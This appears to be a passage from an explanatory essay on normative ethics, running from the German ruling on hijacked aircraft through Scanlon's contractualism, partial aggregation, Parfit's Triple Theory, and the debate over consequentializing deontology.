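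But the two cases differ in more than the length of the gap. When Mary turns the first dial in the slower case, she has no plan to make it up to Carol, so she is simply hurting Carol for David's sake. In the original case, she can choose both turns together. We often judge a step by the plan it belongs to, as when a surgeon cuts open an unconscious patient to repair an artery. So the reply doesn't seem ad hoc, but it has a drawback. Deontologists would have to say that David's claim against the second turn is weaker because his earlier relief was part of the same plan, and Huemer denies that benefiting someone gives us any right to hurt them afterwards.

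Consequentialists easily avoid the paradox by saying that each turn is right by itself. But they would have to say the same if there were only one dial, and they are still committed to operating in Transplant. According to the blog post *The biggest problem with deontology*, Huemer favours weak deontology, though he repeats the puzzle in a later book, with bank accounts in place of torture.

### The German decision on hijacked aircraft

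In January 2005, Germany passed a law that let its armed forces shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop the attack. Six people challenged the law, arguing that it allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the law void because the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in such an operation, and because shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity.

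The court held that the state would be treating these people as "mere objects" by killing them as a means to save others. It did not ask how many people on the ground would survive as a result. It also rejected four arguments for making an exception:

- *The passengers have consented by boarding.* The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- *They are doomed anyway.* The court answered that their lives have the same protection however little time they have left, and that nobody could usually be certain they would die.
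- *They have become part of the weapon.* The court said that this treats people as things.
- *The state must protect the people on the ground.* The court agreed that it must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The judges had no such objection to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board. Attackers are responsible for the attack and can stop it at any time, so the state does not treat them as mere objects when it defends others against them.

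The passengers are probably not a means in the sense that matters in Transplant, since the air force would still shoot the plane down if they were not on it. The court seems to have meant more broadly that the state decides whether helpless people will live or die in order to save others. But a bystander who turns the trolley also does this to the workman on the side track, and most deontologists think turning it is permissible. Deontologists who agree with the court may need to argue that a government owes its citizens something that a bystander does not.

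The ruling is also less absolute than it appears. The court rejected a law that authorised these killings in advance, outside a state of war. It did not decide whether a minister or pilot who shot down such a plane would be guilty of a crime, or whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to defeat an attack aimed at destroying the state itself.

Threshold deontologists could support that ruling without becoming absolutists, because a strict law might be best even if shooting down a plane could sometimes be right. An association of pilots told the court that people would generally have to guess at hijackers' aims until the end. In 2003, an armed man circled above Frankfurt's banking district in a plane and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank, but he turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed. Wonnell warns that thresholds are also open to political abuse,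 because officials have so much freedom to decide when a constraint gives way.

The disagreement returns if we remove the uncertainty. Suppose a plane with 200 people on board will certainly hit a tower in two minutes and kill 3,000 more. If the air force doesn't shoot it down, the passengers live two minutes longer and 3,000 other people die. If killing were permissible only when it saved at least fifty people for each person killed, shooting down the plane would have to save 10,000, so even a threshold deontologist might have to forbid it. But that rule treats taking two minutes of someone's life as no less serious than taking forty years. Threshold deontologists can agree with the court that the passengers have the same dignity as everyone else and still think the passengers have much less to lose.

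## Could principles that everyone can accept reconcile the two views?

*Contractualists* hold that whether an act is right depends on whether we could justify it to each person it affects. For example, if the air force killed the passengers on a hijacked plane to save more people on the ground, it would have to be able to justify this to the passengers. Contractualists agree with consequentialists that everyone's life matters equally, and with deontologists that a larger total benefit isn't enough by itself to justify an act to the people who lose by it.

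The best-known version is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The word "contractualism" can also mean any view that bases morality on agreement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* notes. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name because it suggests that morality depends on a contract, when he thinks it depends on people's reasons for accepting or rejecting principles.

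### Reasonable rejection

We decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle by comparing their objection to living under it with other people's objections to living without it. Each objection must concern how the principle would affect the objector's own life, so nobody can object that it would lower total happiness. They also can't object that it violates their rights, because Scanlon wants this test to explain what rights people have.

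An accident victim who needed our help could reasonably reject a principle that required us to keep every promise. But if a principle let us break a promise whenever someone else would gain more, promises would be worthless, so anyone who relies on them could reject it. Scanlon concludes that the right principle makes exceptions for serious need. This is close to Ross's view, but where Ross weighs a duty of fidelity against a duty of beneficence, Scanlon asks how much an exception would weaken everyone's ability to rely on promises, and whether the people it would help need it badly enough. His approach seems more informative than Ross's appeal to perception, though it still takes judgement.

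Derek Parfit thought that contractualism would demand too much. Suppose Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many. White seems to have the stronger complaint, so it seems Grey must give up the organ. Scanlon replies that we must consider what it would be like to live under such a principle. If people had to surrender their organs to whoever would benefit more, White could keep his new one only until somebody else needed it more. Everyone has reason to want secure possession of their organs, and Scanlon thinks this reason is strong enough to defeat White's objection. Similar reasoning would protect the young man in Transplant. It does not excuse someone who walks past Singer's pond, because being rescued is just as valuable to a child when everyone has a duty to rescue.

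As Scanlon admits, it is more obvious that Grey may keep his organ than that these reasons favour him, so a deontologist may doubt that the second claim explains the first. Scanlon answers that if we can tell White only that Grey has a right to the organ, we haven't explained why White should accept this.

### Jones in the transmitter room

Rule-consequentialists also judge principles by the effects of people's accepting them, but they add up those effects across everyone. Scanlon used an example in 1998 to explain why he would not add them up. Heavy equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If we wait an hour until the match ends, his injury will get no worse, but the shocks will continue.

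Suppose the hour of shocks is 1,000 units bad for Jones, and the interruption is 0.01 units bad for each viewer. If 100 million people are watching, their losses add up to a million units, so a classical utilitarian would leave Jones where he is.

Scanlon compared the complaints one at a time. Jones's 1,000 units far exceed any viewer's 0.01, so no viewer could reasonably reject a principle that requires us to free him. The size of the audience makes no difference, because a larger audience doesn't increase any one viewer's loss. This approach applies the separateness of persons through a definite procedure and avoids the awkward claim that pleasure from football has no value.

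### Why save five rather than one?

Suppose the tide is rising, and we can rescue either one stranger from a rock or five strangers from another rock. All six have the same complaint against a principle that lets them drown. If we only compare one person's complaint with another's, none is stronger, so it seems that we may save the one rather than the five.

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) accepted a conclusion like this. He discussed a choice like Foot's shortage of medicine, in which we can give a scarce drug either to David, who needs all of it, or to five others. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. He argued that if David owned the drug, he could use it to save himself without doing anything wrong, and that therefore not everyone has a duty to prefer the larger number.

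Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examined a parallel argument about a choice between saving X's life and Y's arm. Y would be permitted to save his own arm, so if our duty can't differ from his, we don't have to save X's life either. Parfit denied that the duties must match, because Y may give his own arm special weight and we may not. The same reply works for David. He may keep his own drug, but that doesn't show that a stranger may give him the drug while five people die.

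One can argue for saving the five without adding up people's losses, although, as Lawlor (2006) observes in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, people usually argue as if we must either count the numbers or toss a coin. If none of the six knew who would need the whole supply, a policy of saving the larger group would give each of them a five in six chance of survival, while a coin toss would give each only one in two, so everyone would prefer the first policy. Taurek could answer, however, that David now knows he is the one who needs the whole supply. His complaint depends on that fact, which the argument, like Harsanyi's appeal to an impartial observer, requires him to ignore.

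### Scanlon's tie-breaker and its replacement

Scanlon first tried to solve the problem by treating the extra person as a tie-breaker. Suppose Ann is on one rock and Bob and Carol are on the other. Ann's complaint and Bob's are equally strong. If we may still save Ann instead of the other two, Carol can object that we are treating the case as if she were not there.

Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that Carol's complaint is no stronger than Ann's. It defeats Ann's only when combined with Bob's, and Scanlon had ruled out combining complaints in this way. Scanlon now agrees. He thinks he was wrong to compare complaints strictly one by one, because contractualism requires taking everyone's reasons into account and this method fails to do so.

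His new explanation starts with Ann. If she rejects a principle that requires us to save the larger group, Bob and Carol will both die, and she has to consider both losses. One person can have two reasons against doing something, just as a father has two reasons to leave work early if his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to listen to her music practice. Ann's reason to want rescue counterbalances Bob's, but nothing counterbalances Carol's, so Ann cannot reasonably reject the principle.

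We also need to explain why we *must* save the larger group. Suppose four people, including Dan, are on one rock, and three are on the other. Dan can object only on his own behalf to a principle that lets us save the three instead of the four. If he rejects it, his three companions will live and the three people on the other rock will die. His companions' survival doesn't strengthen his objection, but it offsets those three deaths, so nothing opposes his own reason to want rescue. He can therefore reject the principle, and so can each of his companions.

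Consequentialists may find this a roundabout way to reach the view that four is more than three, but Scanlon can explain that we would wrong each of the four by leaving them, not that we would produce less good. More seriously, the argument applies only when everyone stands to lose the same. To choose between preventing one death and preventing several cases of paraplegia, we would have to know how many cases counterbalance a death, and Scanlon has no general way to tell.

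Scanlon also needs a new answer about Jones, because the viewers' losses might now add up. He answers that those losses are not relevant. Even if the company has taken people's money for an uninterrupted match, its obligation lapses when somebody is in agony, so there are no obligations to the viewers to add together. Scanlon accepts that which interests are relevant is broadly a moral question. His theory therefore explains less than he had hoped, because he wanted to derive moral conclusions from reasons that are not already moral.

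### Adding only the claims that are strong enough

Alex Voorhoeve (2014) offers a test of relevance that does not depend on obligations. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, he defends a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims, a form of *partial aggregation*. Someone's claim is stronger the more they would gain from our help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. We should then satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, giving stronger claims more weight.

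Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are relevant by asking whom people may put first. Suppose Bob can use his own resources to save either himself from paraplegia or a stranger from death. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but Bob may save himself. He may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. So a claim to be spared paraplegia is relevant when weighed against a claim to be saved from death, but a claim to be spared a headache is not. Voorhoeve uses this kind of permission to decide when numbers count, although Taurek had used it to argue that they don't.

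In a survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve reports, 64% said that preventing enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving a life, but that preventing headaches should not, however many there were. 31% thought neither should, and 4% thought both should. Most of the respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence about the wider public. Supporters of partial aggregation also disagree about which harms are relevant to death. Kamm, for example, denies that paraplegia always is.

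Suppose the claim to avoid death has a strength of 8, paraplegia 4, the loss of a limb 2 and the loss of a finger 1, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim against it. Five limbs then outweigh one life, since 10 is more than 8. A thousand fingers do not outweigh a life, because the claim to keep a finger is only an eighth as strong as the claim to avoid death and so is not relevant. They do outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia, because the claim to keep a finger is a quarter as strong as the claim to avoid paraplegia, and 1,000 is more than 400.

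### Horton's dilemma

Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argues that every theory of this kind has unacceptable results when we combine cases. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates the problem with hospital wards. These are the verdicts if we use the strengths above:

| Choice | Left ward | Right ward | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 life (8) | 5 limbs (10) | Right |
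| Second pair | 100 from paraplegia (400) | 1,000 fingers (1,000) | Right |
| Both pairs together | 1 life and 100 from paraplegia (408) | 5 limbs (10) and 1,000 fingers (not relevant) | Left |

The right-hand ward wins each separate choice, but it loses when we merge the wards. This seems very odd, because nobody's injury has changed.

We could avoid that result by first cancelling the life against the five limbs. We would then weigh the fingers only against the paraplegia, and the fingers would outweigh it. But suppose we start with one life at stake in the left-hand ward and a thousand fingers in the right-hand ward, and rightly decide to save the life. A hundred people facing paraplegia then join the left-hand ward, and five people who may lose a limb join the right. The harms added on the left are far greater, yet we would have to switch to saving the people on the right.

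Hart agrees that switching would be absurd and accepts that the two losing wards can win together. He compares them to a football team that wins because its players combine well, though each is worse than the opponent in the same position. The wards interact because a finger counts against paraplegia but not against a death. He proposes matching each claim with the relevant opposing claim closest to it in strength. The limbs are then matched with the paraplegia, nothing offsets the life, and the left-hand ward wins.

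Hart's rule also helps with a requirement that Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, places on such theories, which is that equally strong claims must count equally. Suppose we add ten fingers to each side of the choice between one life and five limbs. If we simply test each finger against the strongest claim on the other side, the ten beside the life count and the ten beside the limbs do not. The totals become 18 and 10, and we must save the life instead of the limbs, although we added the same thing to both sides. Under Hart's rule the fingers cancel out and the limbs still win. (Voorhoeve had confined his discussion to cases in which all the claims on a side are relevant or none are.)

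### Small risks and repeated choices

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, gives a different argument based on everyday risks. You may surely drive to the chemist to get someone an aspirin, even if there is a one in a billion chance that you will kill somebody. But if it is right to do this once, it seems right to do it a billion times for a billion people. You would then expect to cure a billion headaches and kill about one person, which is the exchange that partial aggregation forbids.

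Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the problem does not depend on risk. Suppose twenty arms outweigh a life and twenty fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. You know that you will face three choices:

- On Monday, you can save 2 lives or 40 arms.
- On Tuesday, you can save 80 arms or 1,600 fingers.
- On Wednesday, you can save 3,200 fingers or 1 life.

If you choose correctly each day, you will save 40 arms, 1,600 fingers and 1 life, but if you choose wrongly each day, you will save twice as many of each. The problem comes from a cycle in which arms take priority over lives, fingers over arms, and lives over fingers. In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Privitera (2017) argues that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems this cycle causes.

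Wu replies that a series of correct choices need not be correct as a whole. For example, you should endure one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, however long you have already suffered. But you need not endure decades of pain to spare any number of people an hour each. This example is a good reason to doubt the general principle that correct choices add up to a correct series. It helps less with the three days of rescues, because the rescuer has nothing to lose. It seems better to say that you should plan all three rescues together, and save the two lives on Monday because of what is coming. The right choice on Monday would then depend on people who won't need help until Wednesday. Partial aggregationists can reasonably accept that, since the alternative of always aggregating requires letting a person die to cure enough headaches.

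### Parfit's Triple Theory

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit made a more ambitious attempt to reconcile the theories, arguing that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists have been "climbing the same mountain on different sides". McNaughton and Rawling explain in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* that he wanted to show that the three theories are compatible if suitably interpreted, with rule-consequentialism as the consequentialist one. A review, *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, describes this as part of a case for the possibility of moral progress, which is easier to believe in if the rival traditions do not simply contradict each other.

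Parfit first revised Kant's formula of universal law. Kant asked whether the person acting could will a maxim as a universal law, but a rich and self-sufficient man might happily will that nobody ever help anyone. Parfit therefore asked which principles *everyone* could rationally will. He also replaced maxims with principles, which avoids Kant's difficulties about how to describe a person's policy. He then argued roughly as follows:

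1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. People can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose, meaning that no alternative has stronger reasons in its favour.
3. There are some principles whose acceptance by everyone would make things go best.
4. From an impartial point of view, everyone has most reason to choose these principles.
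5. Nobody has other reasons strong enough to make this choice irrational.
6. So everyone could rationally choose the principles with the best results.
7. There are no significantly worse principles that everyone could rationally choose.
8. So everyone ought to follow the principles with the best results.

The conclusion is a form of rule-consequentialism. Unlike Hooker, who tests codes by imagining that most people accept them, Parfit considers acceptance by everyone.

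The rescue at sea shows how the argument is meant to work. Ann is alone on one rock and five strangers are on the other. Parfit thought Ann could rationally choose the principle "save the larger number", even if it cost her life. She could also rationally choose to save herself, because neither her personal nor her impartial reasons are clearly stronger. But the five could not rationally choose "save the smaller number", since it would be worse for them and worse impartially. So "save the larger number" is the only one of the two principles that all six could rationally choose.

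### Could everyone rationally choose the best principles?

Critics have concentrated on premise 5. An egoist about rationality will say that Ann has decisive reason to save herself. Parfit could reply that we don't think people irrational when they die to save several strangers. Ann would also be choosing a principle for everyone to accept, which means that many more than five lives may depend on her choice. But someone could construct a case in which the best principles would ruin one person's life and be only slightly better for everyone else. It is much harder to believe that this person could rationally choose those principles.

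It is also hard to believe that a mother could rationally choose a principle requiring her to let her own child die to save several strangers. Parfit answered that the best principles would not require this, because the world would be much worse in other ways if parents cared so little about their own children that they would follow such a principle.

A deontologist may object that nobody could rationally choose a principle that permits the surgeon to kill the young man, because the killing would be wrong. Parfit did not allow this reply. The formula is supposed to determine which acts are wrong, so we cannot use beliefs about wrongness to work out what it implies. But once we know what it implies, we can reject it if its implications conflict too badly with those beliefs. This method seems fair, but it means that a deontologist who is sure the killing in Transplant is wrong has a reason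 to reject premise 1.

Susan Wolf suggested that people might rationally prefer principles that protect them from being used without their consent, even if more people died as a result. Parfit called an outcome best if everyone has most reason, from an impartial point of view, to want it. He could therefore reply that if everyone has such strong reasons to want this protection, the principles that provide it may be the best ones. This reply saves the argument, but "best" then need not mean what a classical utilitarian means by it, which makes the agreement between the theories less surprising.

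### Does Scanlon's theory lead to the same principles?

Parfit argued that if the best principles are the only ones everyone could rationally choose, someone must have a very strong objection to each alternative. Nobody could have an equally strong objection to the best principles, since everyone could rationally choose them, so nobody could reasonably reject them. In *Responses* (2017), Parfit acknowledged that Scanlon's formula supports rule-consequentialism only after revisions. In particular, he wanted Scanlon to drop the requirement that objections be personal.

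Scanlon keeps this requirement, although he now lets other people's reasons affect how much would be lost by rejecting a principle. His discussion of organs also suggests a gap in Parfit's argument. One person might reasonably give up secure possession of their own organs in return for a right to demand other people's, and another might reasonably refuse. Even if both choices are rational, it doesn't follow that either person may impose theirs on the other. Similarly, it may be rational for Ann to choose to die for the five and still not unreasonable for her to object. Parfit needs a further argument to get from what people could rationally choose to what they could not reasonably reject.

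Even if the three theories imply that the same acts are wrong, Parfit hasn't reconciled deontology with act-consequentialism. An act-consequentialist still says that the surgeon should operate, whatever the best principles are. In the third volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit tried to narrow this difference too, partly by treating the impartial case for doing the most good as a rival to morality, like egoism, rather than as a theory of morality.

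### Cummiskey's shorter route from Kant

David Cummiskey, in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996), tries to derive consequentialism from Kant's ethics without appealing to what people would agree to. Kant held that rational beings are ends in themselves. If their existence and their capacity to choose have this value, Cummiskey argues, we have reason to protect and promote them wherever we can. Happiness matters too, but less, so no amount of enjoyment could justify killing somebody. But everyone has the same value, so when lives are at stake on both sides, we should save as many people as we can.

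This implies that the surgeon in Transplant should operate if the facts are as described. A Kantian will object that the surgeon treats the young man merely as a means. Cummiskey replies that the surgeon does not treat him as worthless, because the surgeon gives his life as much weight as each of the other five. If the dignity of persons is beyond any price, we can't exchange a person for money or pleasure, but it doesn't follow that one person's dignity forbids us to save five people with the same dignity.

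Cummiskey is right that people's having a value beyond price doesn't by itself imply a constraint, but it doesn't imply a duty to maximize either. Scanlon pointed out in 1998 that someone who values friendship will not betray one friend to make several new ones. Valuing friendship means being loyal to the friends we have, and Kantians can say that valuing rational beings likewise means respecting each one's choices, including the young man's refusal. Cummiskey can answer that the five patients also have choices to make, and will never make them if they die today. To defend the constraint, a Kantian therefore can't rely on the word "respect" alone and has to explain why the young man's refusal settles what may happen to his body, as Quinn and Woollard tried to do.

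## Can every moral theory be rewritten as a form of consequentialism?

Cummiskey starts from Kant's view of the value of persons and concludes that the surgeon in Transplant should operate. Other philosophers keep the verdict that the surgeon must not operate and look for a version of act-consequentialism that implies it. Such a version is possible because act-consequentialism requires us to choose the best outcome but doesn't specify which outcomes are best. To *consequentialize* a theory is to rank outcomes so that act-consequentialism implies the same verdicts as that theory.

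### The recipe

*Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore 2007) gives a simple method for rewriting a moral theory as a form of consequentialism. We take whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right, and use it to rank outcomes instead. For example, if a theory forbids lying because God forbids it, we rank outcomes in which the agent tells a lie below those in which the agent doesn't.

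The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses the case of Abe, who must not break his promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking equally important promises of their own. We can try to build a ranking that gives this verdict in three steps:

1. Count only pleasure and pain. If these come out equal, Abe may break his promise.
2. Count each broken promise as bad in itself, at −10. If Abe breaks his promise, the total is −10, and if he keeps it, the total is −20. So he must break it. Making broken promises worse doesn't help, because two at −1,000 are still worse than one.
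3. Let Abe count his own broken promise three times as heavily as anyone else's. Breaking it now scores −30 and keeping it scores −20, so he must keep it.

The third step works for Abe but not for Bert, who must keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Abe and Carl from breaking theirs. On Abe's ranking, Bert's broken promise scores −10 and the other two score −40 together, so Bert would have to break his promise. Bert therefore needs his own ranking, on which *his* broken promise scores −30.

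Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, argues that no ranking of outcomes shared by all agents can capture a restriction on killing. Suppose John must not kill one person to stop George from killing two, and George must not kill one to stop John from killing two. A shared ranking would have to count John's one killing as worse than George's two, and George's one as worse than John's two. But two killings by the same man are worse than one. John's one killing would therefore be worse than George's two, which are worse than George's one, which is worse than John's two, which are worse than John's one, and it is impossible for John's one killing to be worse than itself.

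This argument assumes that all that matters is who kills and how often. Setiya avoids it with an agent-neutral view on which a killing committed to prevent other killings is worse than several ordinary killings, whoever commits it. Most consequentializers instead accept *agent-relative value*, so the same outcome can be worse relative to Abe than relative to Bert. They defend giving extra weight to Abe's own promises by saying that he has a special responsibility for them, much as Williams thought that Pedro's shootings were not Jim's doing.

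### Two rankings and options

A single ranking of outcomes can account for constraints, but it leaves people free to choose only when outcomes tie. To account for options, consequentializers rank outcomes in two ways and say that an act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both.

Suppose you have one aspirin. It would spare you 10 units of pain from a severe headache, or spare a stranger 4 units from a mild one. In a second case, you have two tablets of a stronger painkiller. You would need both to spare yourself 6 units of pain, because your body is used to the drug, but two strangers would each need only one tablet for the same relief.

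| Act | Everyone's good | Others' good | Everyone's good, with yours counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the aspirin | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Give it away | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Take both tablets | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Give them away | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Theodore Sider's theory uses the first two columns of numbers. Taking the aspirin is better for everyone overall and giving it away is better for others, so the theory permits either. But giving away the tablets scores higher in both columns, so the theory requires it, though most people think you need not give them away. A theory that Portmore names after Scheffler uses the last two columns instead, and permits either choice in both cases.

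The number ten is arbitrary. This theory also faces Kagan's problem of the rich uncle, because it could let Ann kill her uncle for her inheritance unless the rankings also counted a killing by Ann as very bad. We can add that, but the theory then looks more and more like a record of verdicts we had already reached.

### Three reasons to consequentialize

Whether that matters depends on what the ranking is for. Amartya Sen and Portmore want to use it to build a better moral theory. They think act-consequentialists are right to connect what we should do with which outcome is best, and that utilitarians went wrong only in how they ranked outcomes. A new ranking would let us keep that attractive connection without approving of the killing in Transplant.

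James Dreier wants to show that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is empty. Suppose you say that equality helps to make an act right but does not make its outcome good, and I say that it makes the act right by making its outcome good. Dreier thinks we differ only in notation, like two people who give the boiling point of water as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

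A third group treats consequentializing only as a useful tool. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele accept that a consequentialized theory may misrepresent *why* acts are wrong, as long as it gets the verdicts right. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own deontological theory so that he can use the mathematics of decision theory when the facts are uncertain.

S. Andrew Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that the first two of these projects conflict, although philosophers often treat them all as one movement. If a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory in different notation, the counterpart can't be an improvement.

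Dreier's claim seems too strong, because moral theories explain why acts are right or wrong as well as listing which ones are. The theologian William Paley thought we must maximize happiness because God wills it. His verdicts match a utilitarian's, but if he became convinced that God willed cruelty, he would have to call cruelty right, and the utilitarian would not.

Dreier replies that we have no concept of a good outcome independent of what we ought to choose. But an example from Frank Jackson suggests that people can agree about the outcomes and still disagree about what to do. In the example, wonderful things will happen if I raise both arms, and dreadful things if I raise only the left. If I raise neither, things will be all right. I could raise both, but if I raise the left, I won't in fact raise the right. Some philosophers say that I ought not to raise my left arm, because the result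 would be dreadful. Others say that I ought to, because raising it is part of the best thing I can do.

The same method could be used in the other direction, to "Kantianize" utilitarianism. We could say that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that utilitarianism is a Kantian theory.

### Are there exceptions?

Dreier's project depends on the claim that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent, which gives the same verdict on every act in every possible situation. If every theory, plausible or not, had such an equivalent, consequentialism would rule nothing out. In *Consequentialize This*, Campbell Brown (2011) argues that several kinds of theory have no such equivalent.

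One kind of theory allows dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. Suppose Abe has promised Saturday afternoon to two different people. If a theory says that breaking a promise is always wrong, then whatever he does will be wrong. But if we rank his options from best to worst, at least one must come first, and act-consequentialism permits it.

Dreier answers that a theory with such dilemmas isn't plausible. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking instead, on which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Every act then has a better alternative, so every act is wrong. Brown denies that a consequentialist's ranking can be circular, and it is hard to see how someone could aim for the best outcome if there isn't one.

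Partial aggregation raises the same problem because its verdicts about lives, arms and fingers form a cycle. A consequentializer could count saving a life instead of arms as a different outcome from saving a life instead of fingers. This removes the cycle, but if we may divide outcomes this finely, it is unsurprising that we can match almost any list of verdicts.

Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?* that even Aristotle's and Kant's theories can't be rewritten as forms of consequentialism. In Parfit's example, a gangster pays for his coffee only because paying suits him. He does what an honest customer does, but Aristotle would say that he does not act *justly*, and Kant that he does not act from duty. A ranking of outcomes that ignores people's reasons for acting leaves out these judgements. Hurley argues that adding those reasons to the ranking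 merely reproduces Aristotle's or Kant's theory, and the result is no longer a real form of consequentialism. His argument is strongest if these judgements are about whether the act is right. Many philosophers would say that the gangster acted rightly but deserves no credit for it, in which case the consequentialist version still gives the same verdicts as the original theory about which acts are right.

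These exceptions do little to weaken Portmore's project. He wants the most plausible theory overall, so he can reject some common-sense verdicts when the ranking they require is hard to believe.

### Does "good relative to Abe" mean anything?

We know what "good" and "good *for* Abe" mean, but Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, doubts that "good relative to Abe" has any such ordinary meaning. It can't mean "good for Abe", because keeping his promise might be best relative to Abe and still cost him his job. If it is only a technical term, then what is best *relative to* each person is not what attracted anyone to consequentialism. Schroeder had already argued in *Not So Promising After All* (2006) that Portmore's approach fails to preserve the thought that we may always bring about the best outcome.

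*Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* proposes that "good relative to Abe" means good from Abe's point of view, which depends on his attitudes. This meaning doesn't help with constraints, since Abe might not care about promises at all. Hammerton (2017) answers in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* that common sense is already committed to agent-relative value. He argues that common sense requires each person to promote certain states of affairs that concern them in particular, and that we connect such requirements with value.

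Portmore's own solution is to ask which outcome each person *ought to prefer*, instead of which outcome is better. We can understand this question without technical terms. I should prefer my children's safety to your children's, and you should prefer the reverse, though neither outcome need be better for the world. On this version, an act is permissible if the agent has no alternative whose outcome they ought to prefer.

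A deontologist can agree that Abe ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise. As Benjamin Sachs has pointed out, the deontologist then gets the attractive connection between acts and outcomes without becoming a consequentialist. Portmore has to add that Abe ought to keep his promise *because* he ought to prefer that outcome.

### Which comes first?

W. D. Ross, by contrast, argued in 1939 that even if broken promises are bad, we should think them bad only because breaking a promise is wrong. If he was right, the recipe gets the explanation backwards. Abe should want to keep his promise because he made it, and the low rank of the other outcome merely reflects this.

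Portmore replies that whenever we act intentionally, we try to make the world go a certain way, even if all we want is to go for a run. It is then natural to think our reasons for acting come from our reasons for wanting the world to go that way. But a deontologist can accept that every act has an aim and still ask what makes the aim worth having. Abe aims to do what he promised, and his reason for having that aim seems to be the promise.

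This question is difficult to settle by argument. S. Andrew Schroeder thinks Portmore can offer his framework to other philosophers only as a helpful suggestion. Anyone who finds a different explanation more convincing, such as a contractualist, would lose that explanation by accepting the framework. The rankings of outcomes can also be hard to believe. To match an absolute ban on lying, for example, I would have to count my lying now as infinitely worse than other people's lies.

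### Is the surgeon protecting his own record?

Suppose the Mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Christopher Howard thinks you should refuse because of the value of the person you would be killing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that consequentializers must appeal instead to your preference for keeping your hands clean, which is self-indulgent.

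Emet supports this objection by comparing good deeds with bad ones. If Jane would help a stranger slightly more than I would, I should be glad to let her do it, and I would be a glory-seeker if I insisted on helping him myself. Since I shouldn't give good deeds special favour because they are mine, it is odd that I should give bad deeds special disfavour for that reason. A constraint also differs from a parent's concern for a child. I may not break Jane's leg against her will, even to keep her from a trip on which she would break both legs, so the constraint can't come from a special concern for her welfare.

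Emet's own explanation is that other people have claims on what we *do* to them, not on what we prefer. The young man in Transplant can demand that the surgeon not cut him open, but he has no claim on which outcome the surgeon hopes for. So there may be outcomes that we ought to favour but are not permitted to bring about.

### Portmore's Kantsequentialism

Portmore's answer is a theory he calls *Kantsequentialism*. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, he separates the feature that makes an act right from the fact that ultimately explains why it is right. Applied to Transplant, the explanation runs as follows:

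1. The young man is a person, and we owe persons respect.
2. So the surgeon ought to have the aim of not treating him merely as a means.
3. So the surgeon ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't operate.
4. An act is wrong if the agent ought to prefer the outcome of some alternative.
5. So operating is wrong.

The fourth step makes the theory consequentialist, but the explanation begins with the young man. Howard argued that if a reason comes from the victim's value, it can't come from the agent's reasons to prefer an outcome. Portmore points out that this doesn't follow, since it could come from the agent's reasons to prefer an outcome, and those could in turn come from the victim's value.

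*Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* also denies that the surgeon's aim is to have clean hands. In its example, you have given Valentino two doses of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given one dose each to Vladimir and Vasily. One dose is fatal. You then get two doses of antidote, each of which cancels one dose of poison, so you can save either Valentino or the other two. If you wanted above all not to be a murderer, you would save Valentino. Kantsequentialists can tell you to save Vladimir and Vasily, because you have already treated Valentino merely as a means and nothing you do now can change that.

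The same reasoning gives Thomson's verdict that the surgeon who poisoned his five patients may not operate. He has already used them, and operating would mean using a sixth person. Portmore can therefore forbid the operation without saying that the surgeon should care more about what he does now than about what he does over his lifetime.

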